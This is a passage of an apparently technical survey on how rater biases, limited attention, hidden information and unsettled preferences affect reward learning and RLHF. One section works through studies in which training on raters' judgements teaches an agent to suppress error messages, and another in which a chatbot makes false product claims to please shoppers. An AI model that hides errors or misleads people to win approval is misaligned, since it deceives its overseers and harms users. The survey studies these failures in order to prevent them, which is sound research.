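A catalogue of this kind is unlikely to cover every bias. The forum post *What are biases anyway* (2021) argues that what we call biases are mathematically of very different types, so no single template seems to fit them all. For example, the table does not include a rater's tendency to answer differently when a question is reworded, because nothing in the Bellman equation represents the wording.

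Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward. If experimenters inferred it from what people did or said, any mistaken assumption about bias would also affect the answer they were checking against. The researchers built 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions, and 64 candidate rewards. A learner watched a simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its beliefs exactly. Its score was the log loss, the average negative log of the probability it finally gave to the true reward, so lower was better. A learner that had learned nothing would score log 64, or 4.16.

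### How a bias can reveal more than perfect choice

When the learner knew the person's exact bias and its strength, it often learned more from that person than from a perfect planner. After 30 steps, every type of bias except prospect bias was more informative than perfect planning at one or more strengths. Strong optimism was the most informative, followed by the illusion of control at n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise at β = 10. These are the best settings for each bias, and many others made inference harder, especially at the extremes. Some biases can therefore help, but we can't conclude that a typical person's biases do.

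This is because a perfect planner may behave identically under many different rewards. Suppose one option has a reward of θ, which could be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the other has a reward of 0. A perfect planner always takes the first option, so we learn nothing about θ. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3, so we can infer θ from how often the chooser makes mistakes.

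Mutual information measures this. It is the amount by which observing behaviour reduces uncertainty about the reward:

I(θ; behaviour) = H(θ) − H(θ | behaviour),

where H is entropy. In the example, H(θ) is log 10. A perfect planner's behaviour leaves all of that uncertainty in place, so the mutual information is zero. The Boltzmann chooser's rates differ for every θ and leave no uncertainty, so the mutual information is log 10, the highest possible. Chan and colleagues prove that this works for any number of candidate rewards.

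The proof assumes that the learner knows the exact rates, but learning them can take an enormous number of observations. For example, if θ is 9, the person picks the worse option about once in 8,000 choices, and if it is 10, about once in 22,000. The learner must also know β, because choices reveal only the product of β and the reward gap. Without β, the learner loses the extra information about the size of the reward.

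Short-sightedness can be informative for a similar reason. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver trying to join a lane of slower cars, with one of four rewards that differed in how much speed mattered. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four rewards. One who planned only three steps ahead merged if speed mattered little, but left the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. After watching the far-sighted driver, the learner typically still gave the true reward its starting probability of 25%. After watching the short-sighted driver, it typically raised this to 50%.

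Even when a person acts perfectly, a system needs to infer their reward if the surroundings change and copying them no longer works. In the two-option example, if the first option now had a penalty of 5, the system would need to infer whether θ was above or below 5.

### When the learner takes a bias for noise

The advantage disappears if the learner uses the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had it treat every biased person as a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10, inference became much worse, by more than any difference between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. This can happen when it becomes confident in the wrong reward. With 64 equally likely candidates, the initial beliefs have a log loss of 4.16, but if the learner comes to give the true reward a probability of one in a thousand, the loss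 rises to 6.9.

One example is a grid with a large reward some distance away and a small one nearby. A person who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't take the large reward into account and heads for the small one. A learner that assumes noisy but far-sighted planning infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

Some of the damage may come from the value of β. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, and that fitting β made up for much of the harm from some biases. Chan and colleagues kept β at 10, which assumes the rater makes few errors, so their comparison probably overstates what a learner would lose by fitting β and ignoring the bias.

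An approximate model of the bias often helped a good deal. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. It could do better even when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, modelling a person who looked only a few steps ahead as one who discounted future rewards steeply. But the learner needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a perfect planner.

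This is encouraging for anyone who knows roughly how raters go wrong. But the experiments used simulated people in small worlds, each with a single bias that the researchers chose. Real people have several biases at once and change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier work on modelling human error, including that of Evans and colleagues, assumes that the way a person chooses stays fixed. A rater who learns to spot padding after a few hundred responses would violate this assumption.

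### Planning limits in real behaviour

Researchers have since applied models of limited planning to real people. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is Google Maps' model of route preferences, with 360 million parameters and data from 110 million trips. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version that plans only ten steps ahead predicts routes at least as well as one with no limit.

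Kim and colleagues let the planning depth change from moment to moment. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method learns one reward for everyone and several planners that add up this reward over different numbers of steps. Another network sets how much weight each planner gets in each situation. On recordings not used for training, the method's most probable action matched the person's 64.7% of the time for pedestrians and 71.8% for drivers, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For pedestrians, a planner with a fixed depth of five steps already reached 61.0%. For drivers, most of the improvement required more than one depth.

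The new method predicted people's actions better than the standard one, but the two inferred similar rewards, with a correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Retraining either method from another random start gave correlations between 0.80 and 0.88, so changing the model of planning altered the rewards only slightly more than chance variation in training did. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so we can't tell which method came closer to them. A program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward predicted them better than both methods, with 68.9% accuracy for pedestrians and 79.4% for drivers.

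The inferred depth may also be an unreliable measure of foresight. Its correlations with questionnaire scores for anxiety and impulsivity were weak to moderate, and some were no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for performance on the task. On the highway, the change in a driver's depth near other cars did not reproduce well from one training run to the next.

### False beliefs and forgotten facts

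Mistaken beliefs can produce behaviour that no plausible reward explains. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice and therefore plans as if some icy patches weren't there. They let a standard learner fit a bonus for driving on ice, a noise level and a discount rate, with all other rewards set to their true values. The best fit was a driver who moved more erratically than the original, largely avoided one of the two patches that the original crossed, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

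A model that included the tendency to overlook things could recover that tendency from behaviour. The researchers tested this on 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company, and needed about 12 minutes of driving from each. They fixed the list of possible tendencies in advance and assumed that the reward was known, whereas in value learning the reward is usually what we want to find.

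*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models false beliefs that come from forgetting. A simulated person sees an object in one room, walks down a corridor and must turn towards a matching object at the end. At each step, the person may forget what they saw. Someone with a moderately poor memory goes back to check, while someone with no memory guesses without looking. A learner could estimate both the rate of forgetting and the person's current beliefs from these movements. Its average error in the rate fell by 90% within 45 steps. An assistant that used these estimates did not intervene when people had good memories, reminded forgetful people of what they had seen, and told those with almost no memory which way to go. Here too, the learner was given the task and its reward, and it was also given a model of how forgetting worked.

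Writing these programs takes expert work. *AutoToM* (2025) automates part of it by proposing a model of a person's beliefs and goals for each new problem and adjusting the model until it is suitable. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to estimate how likely an action would be for someone with a given goal and belief, which Evans and colleagues had to calculate from an explicit planner. Both methods still assume that people act sensibly on what they believe, so they model false beliefs better than temptation.

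The model closest to a rater's work concerns people who accept or refuse an AI system's suggestions, such as edits to a document. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), Zhu, Katt and Kaski assume that large changes are harder to evaluate and that people tend to refuse what they can't easily evaluate:

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρg(d)]).

ΔV is how much better the person would find the suggested version, and d is how far it is from the current one. The function g turns this distance into difficulty, ρ is the person's sensitivity to difficulty, and κ has the same role as β. If κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, g(d) = d², and a suggestion at distance d is better by d, the person accepts 62% of changes at distance 1 but only 18% of changes at distance 3, although the larger changes are three times as valuable to them. A noise-only learner would infer from the 18% that the larger change makes the document worse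 by 1.5.

The researchers have so far tested this only in simulations, in which the learner estimates the person's preferences and sensitivity to difficulty together. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the person will probably refuse the suggestion that reveals most about this sensitivity. With the numbers above, that suggestion lies at a distance of about 3. An assistant that offers only what people are likely to accept will therefore be slow to learn whether people refuse larger changes because they dislike them or because the changes are hard to check.

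## Raters who cannot attend to everything or see everything

Checking a response properly takes effort, and raters have to decide how much effort each comparison is worth. Economists have a theory of such decisions called rational inattention, which grew out of work by Christopher Sims. A rationally inattentive person could find out anything relevant to a choice, but gathers only the information that improves the decision enough to justify the effort. The theory is close to resource rationality, but it specifies how much effort a given amount of information takes, which lets us calculate how often the person will choose wrongly.

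### From costly information to a logit rule

Matějka and McKay made this calculation in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015). In their model, a person starts with beliefs about how good each option is and can then investigate however they like. Investigating lowers their payoff by κ times the expected drop in their uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is much like subtracting a fixed amount for every yes-or-no question they ask.

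Suppose a rater is choosing between responses A and B. Let ω be the facts that determine how good the responses are, and let u_A(ω) and u_B(ω) be the values of A and B given those facts. P(A|ω) is the probability that the rater chooses A when the facts are ω. P(A) is the average of P(A|ω) over all the facts the rater considers possible, so it is the probability of choosing A before the rater has looked at anything.

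The rater maximises the average value of the choice minus the cost of information. Making A slightly more likely when the facts are ω adds value at the rate u_A(ω) and adds cost at the rate κ log[P(A|ω)/P(A)]. Under the best strategy, the net gain must be the same for both responses, because otherwise the rater could do better by shifting some probability from one to the other:

u_A(ω) − κ log[P(A|ω)/P(A)] = u_B(ω) − κ log[P(B|ω)/P(B)].

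Rearranging gives

log[P(A|ω)/P(B|ω)] = log[P(A)/P(B)] + (1/κ)(u_A(ω) − u_B(ω)).

The last term is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1/κ. The term before it is the rater's default tendency, based on what they expected before looking. If nothing distinguishes the responses in advance, the default is zero and only the Bradley–Terry formula remains. The maximum-entropy derivation reached the same formula by starting from an observer who doesn't know how raters choose, whereas this one starts from the rater's reasons for not looking harder.

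The default tendency can turn a reasonable expectation into a large bias. Suppose one response is better by 1, and the rater expects the better response to be the longer one 70% of the time. The best strategy then gives these results.

| Cost of information κ | Chooses the longer response when it is better | Chooses the longer response when it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 30% |
| 1 | 97% | 84% |

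With κ = 1 and no prior expectation about which response is better, the rater would choose the worse one 27% of the time. If the rater already thought the longer response had more than a 73% chance of being better, looking would no longer be worth the effort, and they would choose the longer one every time. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, describe the same pattern in hiring, where an employer who expects enough of an applicant accepts them without investigating.

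The theory probably suits paid raters better than it suits most people, since Maćkowiak and colleagues expect it to work best for repeated decisions, where people have had time to learn what is worth checking. Its measure of how much attention a task takes is more doubtful. One yes-or-no question would settle whether a display contains 49 or 51 balls of some colour, and the same is true of whether it contains 10 or 90. The entropy formula therefore treats the two tasks as equally demanding, but in experiments people find the first much harder.

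### Close differences and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, builds a model of raters from this theory. For each pair of responses,

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + βΔ.

Δ is the difference in reward the rater would find after taking everything relevant into account. β is the attention the rater gives this difference, and η is the default tendency. β and η can vary from pair to pair.

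Xing derives the logit rule for a given set of facts, as above, but assumes that choice rates in a dataset follow the same form. Xing calls the formula "motivated by rather than derived from" the theory, because averaging over different facts need not preserve the logit form. Also, a rater who already knew the gap between the responses would have nothing to investigate and would choose the better one. The formula holds exactly if the facts about a pair are fixed, the rater doesn't know them in advance, and the best strategy leaves some chance of choosing either response. Even then, η depends only on the rater's expectations and the cost of information, but Xing also uses it to represent the effects of order and layout.

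The variation in β is also an assumption. It requires that information take more effort to acquire for some pairs than for others, and the entropy formula alone doesn't imply that a subtle flaw takes more effort to find than an obvious one. The experiments with balls suggest that such differences are real, at least in perception.

If we accept the formula, a vote can be nearly even because the options differ little in reward or because raters pay little attention to the difference. Suppose raters compare two poems whose rewards differ by 0.1, and give the difference their full attention, so β is 1. They also compare two programs that tidy up a user's files, one of which occasionally deletes a file it should keep. The programs' rewards differ by 5, but few raters read the code closely enough to notice the fault, so β is 0.02. With no default tendency, the log-odds are 0.1 for both pairs, and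 raters choose the better option 52.5% of the time. A reward model that assumes β is always 1 estimates a gap of 0.1 for both pairs, which is correct for the poems but a fiftieth of the true gap for the programs.

More votes on the same pairs would only confirm the figure of 52.5%. If raters may also have a default tendency, even the direction of the gap is uncertain, because 0.1 also equals 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1). This would happen if raters liked the format of the worse response and only partly noticed that it was worse. Xing proves that if each pair can have any default, any set of rewards can fit any set of choice rates. This is an instance of a general problem, that we can't separate errors from values using choices alone, and it is why Xing also looks at response times and gaze.

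### How a correct majority on every pair can give a wrong ranking

A correct majority is enough to rank a single pair, but Xing shows that correct majorities may not be enough when a reward model has to fit several pairs at once.

In the example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There is no default tendency, and the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. Raters prefer the better response in every pair, but they notice the difference between B and C far more easily than the others. If all three pairs are equally common, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is approximately a least-squares problem. With C's score fixed at 0, we choose scores a and b for the other two responses to minimise

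(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. With ε = 0.1, a ≈ 0.27 and b ≈ 0.33. The reward model ranks B above A, although A is better and most raters said so.

| Pair | True gap | Attention β | Raters choosing the better response | Rate under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 48.4% |
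| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 58.2% |

The error comes from the indirect evidence about A and B. The direct comparison puts A ahead by ε. But A beats C by only ε while B beats C by 5ε, so the comparisons with C put B ahead of A by 4ε. The fit gives the direct evidence a weight of two-thirds and the indirect evidence a weight of one-third, so A's fitted lead over B is ⅔ε − ⅓ × 4ε = −⅔ε, which puts B ahead. To get the right order, the researchers would have to collect more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, and they would have no reason to do so without knowing the true rewards.

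A test on the log-odds can detect this kind of inconsistency. In a Bradley–Terry model, each log-odds is a difference between two scores, so going round a cycle cancels everything out:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0.

In the example, the sum is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. Xing proves that such scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. When they do, we can give one response a score of zero and find each other response's score by adding the log-odds along any path to it from the first, since every such path gives the same total.

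Equal attention to every pair passes the test because it multiplies all the true gaps by the same number. But a fixed bonus for length, like the one in the career-advice example, also passes because the biased log-odds are still differences between scores.

### The number of labels that inattention costs

Low attention also makes each judgement less informative. Suppose we know that two responses differ by δ and want to find out which is better. We know β, there is no default tendency, and we will accept an error rate of at most α, whichever response is better. Xing proves that any method needs at least

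n = 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

independent labels. For a 5% error rate with β = 0.1 and δ = 1, this is 4 × 0.81 / 0.01 = 324. With β = 0.01 it is 32,400, and with β = 0 no number of labels is enough.

The formula gives the minimum number of labels, and ordinary methods may need many more. With β = 0.1, raters choose the better response 52.5% of the time, and a simple majority vote would need about 1,100 labels to reach 95% accuracy. The calculation also leaves out raters' default tendencies. A default of 0.2 in favour of the worse response would outweigh the 0.1 from the true gap.

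Reward models pool information from many similar pairs, so researchers don't need hundreds of labels for each pair. But Xing proves a similar limit for learning a whole reward function, even when each question depends on earlier answers. For small gaps, the information in a label is proportional to β², so one label with β = 1 gives about as much information as a hundred with β = 0.1. It could therefore make sense to pay raters to spend longer on fewer comparisons, if the extra time makes them notice more.

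This also complicates choosing which pairs to ask about. Under an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative about the size of the gap when the vote is close to even, which favours asking about those pairs. But if the vote is even because nobody can see the difference, the labels are almost random and carry almost no information.

### Cycles in votes on language models

Xing looked for these inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The dataset contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and kept the largest connected group of models, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs from 32 models.

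Xing split the log-odds into a part that scores for the models could reproduce and a cyclic part that they could not. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes. Random variation in votes creates cycles even when the Bradley–Terry model is true, so Xing fitted that model and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from it to see how large a cyclic share to expect by chance. The average share was 2.5%, and only 0.8% of the simulations had a share as high as the real one (p = 0.008).

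This is fairly good evidence that a single score per model doesn't fit the votes exactly, although the result depends partly on how we treat ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raised the p-value to 0.06. The misfit is also small. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that using scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, out of a maximum of one bit.

Inattention is only one possible cause of cycles in votes pooled from many people and many prompts. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each voter is consistent and fully attentive, but the pooled votes form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. A cycle could also arise if the models are good at different kinds of prompt.

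Xing's breakdown by type of prompt is inconclusive. The excess was largest for coding, where the cyclic share was 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, and Xing points out that code is especially hard to evaluate. But that result could be due to chance (p = 0.088). There was no excess for mathematics, although a wrong step in a proof can be as hard to spot as a bug.

A larger study gives clearer evidence that some pairs produce more decisive votes than others. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of model from one generation and 1.12 for models from the same lab. They attribute this to near-copies differing in only a few details, which people then compare. This fits a model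 in which β varies between pairs, but because of how similar the options are rather than how much effort voters make.

Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard. This is reassuring for ranking models, but less so for training on individual responses, because a model's score averages over many prompts and would hardly change if a few of its answers had a serious hidden flaw.

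### Judging only what is visible

Even a rater with unlimited attention can't judge what they don't see. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. The same can happen when an AI system searches the web, edits files or runs commands, and the rater sees only a summary or a log.

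The first detailed mathematical treatment of this problem in RLHF came from Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, an AI agent produces a history s, which is everything that happened, with a total reward of G(s). The rater sees only an observation o, and has a belief B(s|o) about how likely each history is given that observation. The rater judges the observation by its average reward under this belief:

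V(o) = Σ_s B(s|o) G(s).

The rater prefers o to o′ with probability σ(β[V(o) − V(o′)]), which is the usual Boltzmann model except that V depends on what the rater believes happened. Standard RLHF treats V(o) as the reward of the actual history, so with enough comparisons it trains the agent to produce whatever looks best to the rater.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 5, a failure with a visible error is worth −3, and doing nothing is worth 0. Suppressing errors makes either outcome worse by 1, because problems become harder to find later. The rater recognises a success from the log and assumes that nothing was suppressed. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater thinks there is a 25% chance that it failed and the agent hid the error, and a 75%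 chance that the agent never tried. The rater therefore values such a log at 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 0 = −1.

| Agent's behaviour | True average reward | Average reward as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Tries to install and hides errors | 0 | 2 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −1 |

Training on these judgements teaches the agent to hide errors. Hiding them would stop being the better strategy only if the rater were more than 75% sure that silence meant a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of this example, and the trained agents switched between hiding errors and showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

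Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally prints no message, but the agent can print a long log that the rater would prefer not to read. If the rater assumes that no message means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print the log.

Lang and colleagues describe two ways an agent can depart from the best behaviour. In deceptive inflation, the agent leads the rater to overestimate its behaviour more, so it looks better. In overjustification, the agent leads the rater to underestimate its behaviour less, but it earns less true reward. Both definitions concern the effect on the rater's estimates and do not require the agent to intend anything.

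They also prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever RLHF settles on behaviour that looks best but is not, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best. The proof assumes that each history always produces the same observation. On average,

apparent reward − true reward = overestimation − underestimation.

The learned behaviour has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the best behaviour, so its apparent reward minus its true reward is larger. Raters must therefore overestimate its reward more, or underestimate it less, than they do for the best behaviour. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that a worse policy can look optimal only if errors in its favour make up for the true reward it loses.

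### Learning from what the rater believes

If the learner were given the rater's beliefs, it could treat each judgement as being about what the rater thought had happened. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true rewards, but not always. Suppose a rater who sees a successful installation thinks it equally likely that the agent did or did not suppress errors. Their judgements then depend only on the average of the rewards for those two cases. True rewards of 5 without suppression and 4 with it would produce the same judgements as rewards of 0 and 9, and a learner that inferred 0 and 9 would encourage suppression.

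A learner can recover the rewards, apart from a constant added to every total, if no other possible rewards give the same averages under all of the rater's beliefs. This was true in the example with the long logs, where a learner that took the beliefs into account found the best behaviour and standard RLHF did not. Lang and colleagues tested two settings for each of the two examples. Standard RLHF failed in all four, while the adjusted learner succeeded in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the judgements fitted more than one answer. The learner also knew the simulated rater's beliefs exactly, although Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs do little harm when the judgements have no such ambiguity.

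A real rater's beliefs would be hard to write down in this form, since nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The rater's score is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present. If we know the rater mistakenly thought the hand had grasped the ball, we can treat their approval as evidence that grasping is good and reward actual grasping from then on.

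A rater's mistaken belief can be as useful to the learner as a correct one, if the learner knows about it. Suppose a rater gives 5 to a clip in which they think the robot grasped a vase, and 3 to one in which they think it grasped the vase and cracked it. The learner can infer that the crack is worth −2 to the rater, even if the vase in the second clip was intact. But if the rater never believes that anything has cracked, their scores contain no information about cracks. Lang and Forré prove that the rewards can be recovered when the rater's beliefs across all the observations span, in the linear algebra sense, every combination of features that can occur.

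The learner still needs to know which features the rater uses and what the rater believes about each observation. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal representations of a large AI model might supply features rich enough to include the rater's own. They show mathematically when such a substitute would work, but have not tested it.

### Judging before the results are known

Raters sometimes can't see the future consequences of what they are rating. A shopper may be happy with a chatbot's advice on which television to buy until the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) studied this with a chatbot that advised simulated shoppers who could not check the products' features themselves. A larger language model played the shoppers and gave the ratings. The true benefit to the shopper was −1 for a product that lacked a feature they needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to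 1 for a suitable product at a good price.

When raters gave their ratings straight after the conversation, training steadily raised satisfaction, but the true benefit fell below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the models had that resolution, when none did. Liang and colleagues then tried a version of the training in which raters saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the shopper's needs, before they gave their ratings. Satisfaction and true benefit then rose together. In a study with human participants, people also made better choices with the chatbot trained this way and were more satisfied with it.

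The method works because the chatbot's claims can raise a shopper's expectations but can't change the simulated outcome. Even an inaccurate simulation doesn't reward the chatbot for misleading shoppers, as long as the simulation's errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. But in the experiments, the researchers had a complete list of each product's features, so the simulation could show whether the advice was good. It may take years to find out whether career advice was good, and a simulation that leaves out an important consequence would hide it from the rater, just as the original response did.

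## Answers given without a settled preference

The models of raters described so far all assume that each answer reports a preference, however badly. A rater who misses the bug in a program would still rather have the program that works. But people also answer questions on which they have no preference, and they sometimes form one only because somebody asked. A better model of their errors can't help in these cases, because there is no earlier preference to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF developers should find out whether answers express preferences before working on how to combine the answers.

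### Non-attitudes

The classic evidence is Converse's (1964) *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, which studied Americans surveyed on the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers two years apart were only weakly correlated, and the correlation over four years was almost the same. If people had changed their minds gradually, the four-year correlation should have been much lower. For example, if the correlation over each two-year period were 0.4, steady change would give 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 over four years. Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions and many others answered more or less at random.

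Critics replied that the same pattern would appear if everyone had a settled opinion but made random mistakes in reporting it, since such mistakes lower the correlation equally over any interval. But few researchers doubt that some answers are non-attitudes, given by people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Many rating tasks don't let people answer "I don't know", though Ghafouri and colleagues point out that allowing this answer can change survey results dramatically.

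How raters choose when they have no preference affects what a reward model learns. Suppose 40% of raters firmly prefer response A and the other 60% pick at random. A wins 70% of the comparisons, so the reward gap between A and B looks smaller than it would without the random answers, but A is still correctly ranked higher. If the 60% instead pick the longer response, and B is longer, B wins 60% of the comparisons and is ranked higher.

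### Preferences constructed on the spot

*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes two decades of research suggesting that people often construct a preference while answering, instead of reporting one they already had. The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, in which someone offered a 90% chance of $10 or a 10% chance of $90 may choose the first but ask a higher price to sell the second. Choosing and pricing should give the same ranking, and Slovic asks in what sense a preference exists if the ranking depends on the method. Raters might likewise rank two responses one way when comparing them and the other way when scoring each separately.

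Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference reflects things the person cares about. For example, a rater may prefer one piece of career advice when thinking about practical steps and another when thinking about encouragement. Whether such a preference counts as a true one is a separate question.

People are also poor at explaining their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position. Wu then tested 50 people on a standard RLHF task, in which they chose the better of two chatbot responses and explained why. For four of each person's choices, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. After one swap, a participant who had chosen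 a sensible account of why Lucifer is called the morning star praised the rejected response, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

This is good evidence against relying on raters' explanations. It is weaker evidence that the original choices were arbitrary, because nobody asked the participants to choose again and the page showed only one of the two responses. Some participants who reported nothing odd still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

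### Different readings of the same question

Raters can also have settled preferences but understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Psychologists call it measurement non-invariance when the same question measures different things in different people. They look for it by comparing answers to one item among people who score similarly on the rest of the questionnaire. On depression questionnaires, for instance, women tend to report more crying than men whose other answers are equally severe, so the item partly measures something besides depression.

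In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a 2026 study, people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point, though a one-point change on that scale isn't trivial. But different people often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The raters may have had firm but different ideas of when two texts mean the same thing, but they may also have differed in how generously they used the scale.

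If raters disagree because they read "helpful" differently, the remedy is a clearer question. Training a separate reward model for each rater would treat a misunderstanding as a difference in values.

### Testing ratings for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues sort answers into four categories, each with its own treatment.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
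|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Very different answers to the same item on different occasions | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement based on whatever stands out at the time | Different answers when the wording changes | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty question | Answers that make no sense for the task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
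| Genuine preference | A real value or taste, perhaps not fully formed | Similar answers across occasions, wordings and related questions | Train on it |

Tests for a settled preference compare answers that should match if the rater has one. A rater might see the same item twice, a reworded version of it, or the same two responses in the opposite order. Researchers can also check whether a rater takes similar positions on different questions about the same value. None of these tests detects a rater who consistently misreads the question.

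Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their scores for the responses. They found 44 cases where someone scored identical text from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That reply could seem balanced or evasive.

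People sometimes give very different scores to the same text. But the figure of 25 out of 44 is weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are. The researchers looked only at inconsistent answers, and they decided whether an answer was a non-attitude partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes. PRISM participants also often scored several responses side by side, so the score for a greeting may have depended on the other responses on the screen.

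A wider count has a similar weakness. Among 683 pairs of PRISM ratings in which one person scored responses to nearly identical prompts, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points. But only 65 of those 136 pairs were ratings of the same response. In the rest, the person scored two different responses, and one may have been better. In a much larger pool of pairs, reported in an appendix, 55% differed by at least 15 points.

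The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored 150 chatbot prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings. For three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown.

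A swing from 100 to 0 is hard to defend. But a single researcher judged which pairs were equivalent, and one of those judgements is debatable. It treats a question about how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them" as equivalent to a request for detailed steps, which someone could reasonably consider more dangerous.

### How much removing raters changes the result

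For their main results, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from an equally large random set of that rater's scores.

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as they would across randomly selected prompts. Raters with higher ratios tended to give lower harm scores (correlation −0.65). In their abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters moves the mean score by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

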